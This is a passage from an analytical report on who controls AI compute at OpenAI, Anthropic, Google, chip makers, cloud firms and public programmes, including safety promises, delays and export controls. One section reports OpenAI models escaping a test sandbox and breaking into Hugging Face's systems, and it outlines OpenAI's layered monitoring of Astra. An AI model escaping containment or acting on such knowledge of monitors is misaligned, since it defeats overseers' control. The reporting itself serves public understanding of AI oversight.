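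It is harder to show that any of these decisions changed what AI systems do. Gemini's trouble with the board game is weak evidence that Google's priorities shaped the model, because rivals' models failed too. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, are a better example. Chen told Core Memory that the decision to pursue them was very unpopular because pretraining and post-training were already working well. Pachocki and others believed in the idea, and it took a lot of steering to get the company to support it. The first such model, o1, came out in 2024, and the approach then spread through the industry.

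Chen has an obvious interest in telling the story this way, and he does not separate the effect of compute from that of persuasion and staff. But if his account is broadly right, a few leaders used their control of resources to get a new kind of system built sooner than it otherwise would have been. The leaders who had backed that unpopular idea later decided against Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning, and nobody yet knows whether they were right the second time.

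### Who can overrule the executives

Executives made the decisions in all of these disputes. Boards oversee these executives, and in some companies another body chooses the board. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, the board directs a corporation's business, so directors can ask to see a compute budget and reject it, though they may not do so in practice.

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five independent trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that the trust does not manage daily operations, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that it has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Trustees who objected to how Anthropic divided its compute could press or replace the directors,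 who would then have to change the budget or the management. This would be a slow way to contest compute allocations, which managers may revise within weeks.

Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust must also receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. A contract for $110 billion of compute might require notice, but moving a few thousand chips between teams would not. Trustees might have more success pressing for a fixed share of compute for some purpose, such as the 20% that OpenAI pledged to safety research in 2023. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article.

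Anthropic's seven co-founders, acting by majority vote through a company called Founder LLC, control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Some of the founders also run the company, including Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president. Another founder, Tom Brown, went to see Elon Musk in March 2026 to negotiate for SpaceX's chips. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's compute, get shares without general voting rights.

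The shares Anthropic offers to the public come with little control, since all the ordinary shares together carry only 49.9% of the general vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that it may make decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests. Investors can use the filing to estimate how much of the compute bill goes to research, but without knowing how Anthropic decides on that amount, they would struggle to tell whether the choice was considered or improvised.

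At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, under a restructuring completed in October 2025. The foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model. This gives the committee strong power over finished products, but by the time it acts, the company has already used the compute to develop them.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has no such trust or foundation above its board. Brin and his co-founder Larry Page hold about half of the shareholder votes, so they effectively elect the board, including any director who might object to Brin's reallocation of compute.

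## What happens when a company promises or restricts compute?

A company can promise a share of its compute to safety research, as OpenAI did in July 2023. People who worked with the team that was promised the compute have since described what it received. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted where one of its models could run, and in September it published figures on where the GPUs went. That November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed a large training run.

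### The promise to the Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend).

OpenAI made the promise twice in the announcement, in different words. At the top, after introducing the team, it wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it would spread the 20% over the next four years to solve superintelligence alignment, and that it expected many teams to contribute.

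OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the amount was fixed while the company kept growing. Suppose OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its 2023 chips and its fleet had grown 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate for the world's AI compute. The reserved chips would have made up under 8% of the fleet after one year, 3% after two, and about 1% after three. Many people understood the promise as a fifth of OpenAI's compute even as it grew, which would have been a much larger commitment.

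The schedule was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article based on half a dozen anonymous sources, reports that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team received an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, OpenAI's researchers could ask for extra GPUs, known as "flex" compute, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither executive responded to Fortune,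 nor did OpenAI.

The team, which had about 25 members near the end, published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But one source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired chief executive Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Sutskever never returned to work after the dispute, and the sources said he was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. In May 2024 he and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned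 its remaining members.

In an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it got only 1% to 2% of the company's compute, according to the passages quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. If the 1% to 2% is a share of chips, the team's share of actual computation was even lower. OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it was saving better hardware for work that made money.

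The vague wording might explain such a small share, though not through growth in OpenAI's fleet alone. For 1% to 2% of the company's compute to equal 20% of the 2023 amount, the fleet would have had to grow ten- to twentyfold in less than a year. A schedule of 5% a year is harder to rule out. If the fleet had already grown 2.6-fold, 2% of it would equal about 5% of the 2023 fleet, though 1% would equal only half of that. If the schedule left most of the compute for the fourth year, which ends in July 2027, nobody could show that OpenAI had missed it.

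But there is little sign that OpenAI was following any schedule. The New Yorker reports that when Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had believed the company was on track, she would presumably have said so. Leike himself described the promise as "a pretty effective retention tool".

OpenAI later described the promise more broadly. In a July 2024 letter, five senators asked whether the company still planned to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what share it would dedicate (US Senate, 2024). OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment, which it said had always covered safety efforts across the company rather than one team. Altman then posted, as NDTV reported, that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the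 entire company". His version left out the 2023 baseline and the four-year period.

The original announcement supports part of this, since it mentioned many teams, but not the counting of every kind of safety work. OpenAI described the new team's research as additional to its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If that existing work counts towards the 20%, the company could meet some of its promise by carrying on as before.

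### A different 20%

OpenAI gave another 20% figure in August 2026, this time for the overhead of monitoring its own models. The previous month, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills had escaped their sandbox, a sealed test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk in the company's safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own.

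OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the expanded monitoring that followed. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages OpenAI's staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

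The monitoring is compulsory for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Astra, it applies to all inference with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads.

This is a much smaller commitment than 20% of all compute. If monitored inference takes up a quarter of a company's compute, monitoring it takes another 5%. Even if OpenAI used all its compute for monitored inference and the monitors, the monitors would take only about 17% of the total (0.2 ÷ 1.2).

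The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its compute the monitoring system covers. A spokesperson said the cost came from internal research and that customers would not pay for it. Coverage has since grown. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings. In August, Altman told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute", in remarks quoted by thezvi, but this is too vague to compare with the 2023 promise.

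The two commitments also work differently inside the company. The Superalignment team had to ask for GPUs, and executives could refuse. Under the monitoring commitment, any team that runs Astra with tools must also run the monitors, so the compute for safety rises automatically with use of the model. Executives could still reduce it by exempting some workloads, but that would require changing a rule, which is more noticeable than declining a request.

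Additional monitoring does not make up for the reduction in research, though, because it is designed to detect dangerous behaviour in models that OpenAI is already running. The compute promised in 2023 was meant for developing methods to control much more capable models, a problem for which the company said it had no solution at the time.

### Where Astra's GPUs went

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra are a rare case in which a company's own figures show what happened to its compute when it limited one use of it. OpenAI imposed the restrictions in two steps. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the container service it used for training, which runs each job in its own isolated environment, and then restored it with tighter restrictions. During this period, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended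 for release. On 7 August, it limited Astra to research environments with higher security because of the evidence about Astra's hacking abilities.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the second step, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell "a further 59.2 percent", while the allocation to other classes of model rose 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall.

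OpenAI did not publish the number of GPUs, but the three percentages are enough to work out the proportions. If *A* is the allocation to Astra-class models before the restriction and *B* is the allocation to all the others, then:

0.172 × *B* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

This makes *B* about 2.9 times *A*. Setting the total before the restriction at 100 gives these amounts:

| | Before | After | Change |
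|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

Astra's share fell from about a quarter to a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers using the GPUs for other work when they could not use them for Astra, and it had anecdotal reports of this. One would expect this at a company whose leaders rank about 300 projects and turn down many requests, because other projects are waiting for any GPUs that one has to give up.

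Earlier changes in compute use make the figures weaker evidence of substitution than they first appear. By 7 August, the July shutdown had already sharply reduced the compute going to reinforcement learning, and teams were still adapting their work to the new environment, so some of the 17.2% rise may be other projects recovering. Some of Astra's fall may also have come from the end of tests of the safety and security improvements. Those tests used most of the GPUs allocated to Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August, so Astra's allocation would have dropped as they finished, even without a new restriction. OpenAI has no comparison group that would separate these effects.

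The data also cover only one week of selected reinforcement learning workloads at one company. They leave out pretraining and the GPUs that serve customers, so compute could have moved into or out of the workloads OpenAI analysed. The pattern might look different over several months. Teams could move their Astra jobs into the secure environments and take their GPUs back, or the other projects could run out of useful experiments.

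A stable total also does not mean that research continued at the same speed. Researchers may learn less about the frontier from an hour of GPU time on an older model than from an hour on Astra. OpenAI wrote in August that the new security requirements had caused great cost and delays to frontier research, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. But the delay to Astra itself was short, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after it imposed the second restriction.

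The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the figures as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the restriction was meant to keep a possibly dangerous model in a more secure place. It could do that no matter who used the spare GPUs, provided the other models were less dangerous. The figures are more discouraging for anyone who hopes to slow AI development by restricting particular models. Unless a company also limits its total compute, most of the compute it takes from one model may go to the next.

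OpenAI similarly concludes that debates about the pace of AI should also cover how best to use compute that falls under new controls. It had already faced this choice when many Astra jobs had to wait until it could move them into the secure environments, and it moved safety and alignment work first. This gave safety researchers, for a few weeks, the kind of priority that the Superalignment team never got.

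### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers now need to slow down enough to steer it safely. This was a change for Anthropic, which had said in August that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held.

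The company wanted the time to protect its model weights (the trained parameters) from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved, mostly from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams.

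Amodei argues that a six-week delay is substantial because the competition is close. He said that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If Anthropic leads a rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead. It uses up between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over a Chinese developer.

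The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, got a much smaller number when it estimated how much later dangerous AI capabilities would arrive. The group's model gives a median delay of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). That is about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic postponed the run. By the same modelling, waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would have a larger effect, if Anthropic kept doing it.

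The effect is small mainly because research did not stop. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that Anthropic was continuing smaller-scale research, which would offset some of the delay but by no means all of it. Final training runs account for a minority of research spending at the companies for which estimates exist, so a company can postpone one and continue most of its research. If researchers find a better training method in December, the January run can use it.

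A delayed run may also make up some of the lost time because more chips arrive during the delay. Forecasts had Anthropic's compute growing about fourfold during 2026, or 17% every six weeks. At that rate, a run that would have taken 90 days in November would take about 77 days in January if it got its full share of the new chips. This would recover 13 of the 42 lost days, before counting any improvement in methods, though Anthropic may not use its new chips this way.

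Both numbers could be right, because Amodei is comparing Anthropic with its rivals and the AI Futures Project is estimating when a capability will exist. If Anthropic stopped all its research for six weeks while a rival one month behind kept going, Anthropic would lose its lead, but dangerous capabilities would arrive at most about a month later because the rival would still develop them. If every company stopped for the same six weeks, none would lose ground to the others, but the capabilities would arrive about six weeks later.

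The estimate of two to three days comes from a model of how AI research will speed up as AI takes over more of it, and nobody can yet check that model against events. Lifland also describes the estimate as the effect of delaying a pretraining run, so it probably leaves out the transfer of more than 100 people, some of them senior technical leaders. If those people were important to making Claude more capable, their absence could slow Anthropic more than the delay does.

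Some critics doubt that the delay hurt Anthropic much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of "more than a month" in pretraining a new model, and also points out that outsiders cannot confirm the dates. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, so its products that season came out as usual. A postponed pretraining run affects later models, and any loss of customers would also come later.

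The delay is also meant to allow time to finish the security and alignment work before the run begins, which neither estimate measures. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a related point about OpenAI's pause in August, arguing that pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet a safety standard, not a fixed delay. Anthropic's plan partly fits that description, since Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Lifland thinks the work will take far longer. He expects that making the risks very small would require many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China, because the American lead is much too short to allow such a long slowdown.

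## How do chip makers, cloud companies and public programmes decide who gets compute?

Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use to train models. Both rent it from cloud companies, as Epoch AI notes, and the cloud companies buy chips that a few manufacturers make in limited numbers. Most of these suppliers have more orders than they can fill, so they have to choose whom to serve first.

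### Machines, factories and memory

The chip supply chain starts with ASML, whose most advanced lithography machines have no substitute. ASML keeps some influence over its machines after selling them because they need its parts and repairs. Vipra and Myers West (2023) noted in *Computational Power and AI*, an AI Now Institute report, that Dutch export rules required ASML to get government approval before servicing certain equipment in China.

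TSMC, which buys ASML's machines, had 75% of the contract chipmaking market in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung had 6% and China's SMIC 5%. These shares cover chips of every kind, so they understate TSMC's position in AI chips.

An AI chip consists of a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data, mounted side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and TSMC does most of the assembly, known as advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory became the main constraint after TSMC expanded its packaging lines. Four American designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) took nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half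 of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. The same four used only about 11% of the most advanced processor capacity, and could still outbid phone and PC makers for more of it.

Buyers get priority for these parts mostly by committing money early. Nvidia reserved more than half of TSMC's packaging capacity for 2026, according to a DigiTimes report cited in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines. A start-up with a better chip design but no reservation may not be able to get its chip made.

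### Nvidia's queue

Four or five customers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that customers share forecasts with the company before placing purchase orders, which it fills in the order they arrive. He said it may serve a later customer first if an earlier one's data centre isn't ready. He also said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder or raises a price it has quoted, because he wants customers to be able to depend on it.

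If a seller keeps its price steady during a shortage, who goes without depends on the queue rather than the price. Huang's seemingly neutral rule favours companies that can forecast their needs years ahead, pay for huge orders and finish buildings on time. Nvidia also affects who can join the queue. Huang said the company goes out of its way not to pick winners among AI developers, but he also said it had made an investment on the scale of $30 billion in OpenAI and would help new cloud companies get started.

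His account may be incomplete. The US Department of Justice has been asking about Nvidia's sales practices and whether it has pressured customers, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. The wider investigation began under President Biden and has not led to a lawsuit.

### The price of a cloud contract

Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Early in the AI boom, a small company could rent a cluster from Amazon without a long commitment. Cloud companies now demand multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30% of the cost upfront, the Wall Street Journal reported in an article carried by the Hindustan Times. Some also require a start-up to find a guarantor who will pay if it can't.

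These terms can exclude a company that could easily afford the compute it needs. The Journal describes a start-up that wanted 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and couldn't find a suitable contract. At $3 per chip-hour, two months would cost about $520,000. A three-year contract for the same GPUs would cost $9.5 million, and a 30% deposit would be $2.8 million, more than five times the price of the run. The start-up's backer, Y Combinator, set up a shared cluster for its companies. Other investors now reserve chips or guarantee contracts, so they also help decide who gets compute.

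### Anthropic's search for chips

Suppliers can also refuse large developers, as Meta did when Dario Amodei phoned Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, to ask for capacity for Anthropic. The Journal's sources gave no reason for the refusal, but Meta may have wanted the chips for its own models, preferred not to help a competitor, or both. Anthropic found plenty of compute elsewhere, though the refusal may have delayed it or raised its costs. By November, its commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, had reached about $900 billion.

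One of those suppliers was SpaceX, which leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1's capacity, more than 300 megawatts. SpaceX had reason to find a tenant, because the site had an awkward mixture of GPUs and, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had run into delays connecting it to its other data centres. The arrangement then grew, and IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Anthropic's payments were due to rise from $1.25 billion a month to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, expected in December 2026. The agreements run through 2029, with a ceiling of $120.5 billion.

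SpaceX at first wanted to be able to take the chips back quickly. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Musk wrote in May that the short term of the lease was "our request, not Anthropic's". Under the terms SpaceX disclosed in June, either side could give 90 days' notice from about August. By October, SpaceX had sold more compute and given up some of its freedom to withdraw it, as the earliest date for giving notice had moved to early 2027.

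SpaceX also had more to lose by withdrawing. A single customer, which a Bloomberg source identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter. To replace that income, SpaceX would need another tenant willing to pay billions of dollars a month or an equally valuable use of its own for the computing power, and it might find one in a shortage.

### Commercial terms and safety terms

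In February, three months before the first lease, Musk publicly called Claude "misanthropic and evil" and told Anthropic to fix it. In May he wrote that Anthropic's senior team had impressed him and that "No one set off my evil detector." His opinion of Anthropic evidently mattered to him, but the terms reported from the two companies' filings concern capacity, price and notice, not changes to Claude. A right to leave for any reason would let SpaceX leave over safety, or simply because Grok needed the chips.

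Under the rule Huang described, a customer needs only to have placed an order and to have somewhere to put the chips. Vipra and Myers West report that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a stricter rule in 2023, under which chip makers would sell only to companies that could show they used AI safely and ethically.

Cloud companies have sometimes cut off customers over their conduct. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, because it had not removed posts that encouraged violence. Parler was back online with another host about a month later. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move its data to Amazon.

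In both cases the supplier acted after public criticism, and the danger did not come from a frontier model. There is no well-documented case of a chip maker or cloud company withholding compute from a leading developer until it met a safety standard. A supplier would have little commercial reason to try, because it would lose a very large customer, possibly to a rival that set no such condition. It would also have to judge safety work that it may not understand.

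### Public programmes

Governments can allocate compute for reasons other than profit, but their programmes are much smaller than private fleets, as the 2025 figures below show. The last column compares them with Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI's fleet in December 2025.

| Programme | Who applies | Who chooses | Size in 2025 | Share of OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
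| US National AI Research Resource (pilot) | Researchers and teachers at US institutions | National Science Foundation and partner agencies | Pooled and donated computing time | No single fleet to compare |
| EU AI Factories | Start-ups, small companies, researchers | EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body | About 24,000 chips in JUPITER, its largest machine | About 1.4% |
| UK AI Research Resource | Researchers, public bodies, small companies | Government and its research funding agency | 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI, its largest machine | About 0.3% |
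| IndiaAI Mission | Start-ups, researchers, students, public bodies | A government mission with expert reviewers | About 38,000 chips of several makes | Roughly 2% |

The American programme began as a pilot in January 2024. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on the full version over six years, which is about what Anthropic now spends on compute in 24 days. The pilot combines time on government supercomputers with credits from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Vipra and Myers West had criticised an early version of the plan because it would have meant licensing contracts with one or a few of the big cloud companies. The pilot partly avoids this by using the government supercomputers. India's programme relies more on the private sector, since the government subsidises chips that private cloud companies own.

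EuroHPC gives small companies free computing time and handles modest requests quickly. Requests for more than 50,000 chip-hours go through a fuller review. The 100-billion-parameter training run from the earlier example needs 5.6 million chip-hours, more than a hundred times that threshold. EuroHPC's JUPITER supercomputer could finish the run in about ten days, but only if all its other users, including climate scientists and physicists, stopped using it.

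The known results of the public programmes are mostly project counts and some models well behind the frontier. The American pilot had supported about 400 research teams by 2025. Tilde, a Latvian company, won two million chip-hours on a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland and released an open 30-billion-parameter model for European languages. India lent Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, 4,096 H100s for about six months, and Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in early 2026. Even at 30% of peak speed for the whole period, Sarvam's chips could have done no more than about 2 × 10^25 operations, a twenty-fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4.

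Some models trained on public compute serve languages that larger companies may neglect, which was one purpose of the public programmes. These models don't show that a government could use its own compute to influence what frontier developers do. A more promising use of public compute is research that those developers have little reason to fund. In 2023, the UK promised its frontier AI taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, priority access to the national supercomputers. Testing someone else's model takes far less compute than training one, so a small public fleet can accomplish more by testing models than by training them.

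### Votes on data centres

Towns and counties also take part in allocation, because data centre developers usually need their permission to build. A 300-megawatt site draws about as much power as 240,000 American homes.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost almost all of them, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

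A town can refuse a data centre more firmly than most cloud companies can refuse a customer, because it doesn't depend on income from renting out computing power. But it controls only its own land, so the developer can look for another site, and the likely effect on AI as a whole is delay and higher costs. Those effects could become significant if enough places refuse, and local opposition is already slowing construction, according to the Journal. Blocking a data centre gives residents no influence over which models run in the ones that do open, and few of their stated objections were about that.

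### The objection from concentrated power

Anyone who governs AI through compute has to work with the companies that already hold it. Vipra and Myers West argue that scarce compute increases these companies' economic and political power, and encourages them to rush out products and lock customers into their clouds. If a government asked these companies to decide which developers were safe enough to serve, it would add a public responsibility to the power they already have. A cloud company that also builds models could cite safety when it refused a competitor, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason.

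Public compute may not solve this. Vipra and Myers West point out that national programmes were spending hundreds of millions of dollars while Amazon alone planned to invest $35 billion in Virginia data centres. Giving researchers more capacity also leaves the market's structure unchanged.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in the US National Bureau of Economic Research chapter *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give a reason to expect AI itself to increase centralisation. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. Google's internal market for compute credits relied on a similar idea, since researchers knew more about their own experiments than any manager did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's objection by turning local know-how into data that a headquarters can own, and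 by letting the headquarters process much more of that data.

Their model compares a firm in which headquarters owns all the assets with one in which local managers own them. Central ownership creates more total value if

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

Here *N* is the number of local units and *K* is the number headquarters can process. λ is the factor by which central coordination raises the value of each person's effort, and α is the share of that value a manager could still produce alone. With 100 units and an α of 0.5, if headquarters can process 20 units, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 7.6 for the condition to hold. If AI lets headquarters process all 100, a factor of about 1.5 is enough.

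The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can win even when the condition isn't met. The early evidence is only suggestive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to American retail, where the four largest firms' share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, but most of that rise happened before modern AI. They also list forces that work against centralisation, such as rare situations that AI handles badly and laws that require human decisions.

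Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter is about firms in general, not compute policy, but it bears on a weakness of compute governance that Sastry and colleagues acknowledged, which is that an allocator has to know which projects will do good. If AI can read every research proposal and log file, the allocator may choose better, but it would not become more answerable to the people it turns down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the political danger depends less on centralisation than on whether those in charge are accountable.

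### Access, public shares and disclosure

Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, proposes remedies that American regulators have used on other networks. Mark Zuckerberg promised in August that Meta would commit most of its compute to people's individual goals. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, objects that the tech companies would still make every decision about it. She proposes requiring large owners to disclose how much compute they control, who receives it (including themselves), and on what pricing terms. Where necessary, the law would also require them to serve customers without discrimination, as it has long required telephone companies to do.

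Her newest idea is to reserve part of each new data centre for nonprofits, local governments and schools, much as cable companies had to set aside channels for public use. Even 1% of the compute that the five biggest owners held at the end of 2025 would have been roughly 110,000 H100-equivalents, between four and five times the size of the public supercomputer JUPITER.

Somebody would then have to divide up that share. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, suggests letting the users do it, as in the irrigation systems and fisheries that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied. Ostrom found that communities can manage a shared resource for centuries if, among other things, they set clear boundaries, monitor its use, and let the people affected by the rules help to change them. Compute is like these resources in that a chip-hour used by one group is gone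 for the others. But fishers often share a fishery because nobody can easily keep the others out, whereas the owner of a data centre can refuse access, so a compute commons probably needs a law or a public budget to get started.

A duty to serve everyone would also conflict with safety. A cloud company that had to treat all customers alike could not refuse a reckless developer, and the case for compute governance depends on the power to refuse. The law could make an exception for dangerous customers, but a regulator or a court would have to define them so that the company could not use the exception to exclude its rivals.

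Supporters of compute governance, such as Sastry and colleagues, reply that oversight is feasible only because compute is concentrated. A regulator that gets reports from five companies can learn about most of the world's AI compute. If 5,000 companies owned the same chips, the regulator would need far more staff and would miss more of the chips. But five companies can also organise against a regulator more easily than 5,000 could.

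This reply is a stronger argument against breaking up the large owners than against making them disclose what they do. Goodman's disclosure rule would give a safety regulator much of the information it needs and let customers and competitors see when an owner favours itself. It would also reveal commercial secrets, which is one reason to expect the owners to resist it.

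## Do controls on chip exports hold back a country's AI?

No cloud company is known to have withheld compute from a leading developer over safety, but the United States has restricted China's access to compute since October 2022, mainly for national security. Its export controls are the largest test so far of whether those who control compute can slow someone else's AI. China has had four years to look for substitutes, and researchers have tried to estimate how much compute each one provides.

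### From chip sales to rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued its first major rule on 7 October 2022. It required exporters to get a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers that contained them, or certain chipmaking machines, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The limits partly depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. A year later BIS switched to testing performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its area. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to make resale harder, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains.

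In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) said the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry. A month later the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. The rule exempted eighteen allies and capped exports to many other countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). It also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models, so it would have controlled some finished AI systems as well as chips. The government never enforced the rule, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS announced its withdrawal in May 2025, two days before it was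 due to take effect.

President Trump then loosened the controls on Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. BIS had refused such sales to China by default, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review. Exporters must show that the computing power they send won't exceed half of what goes to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Chips that enter the United States for the required testing also face a 25% tariff, as The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes.

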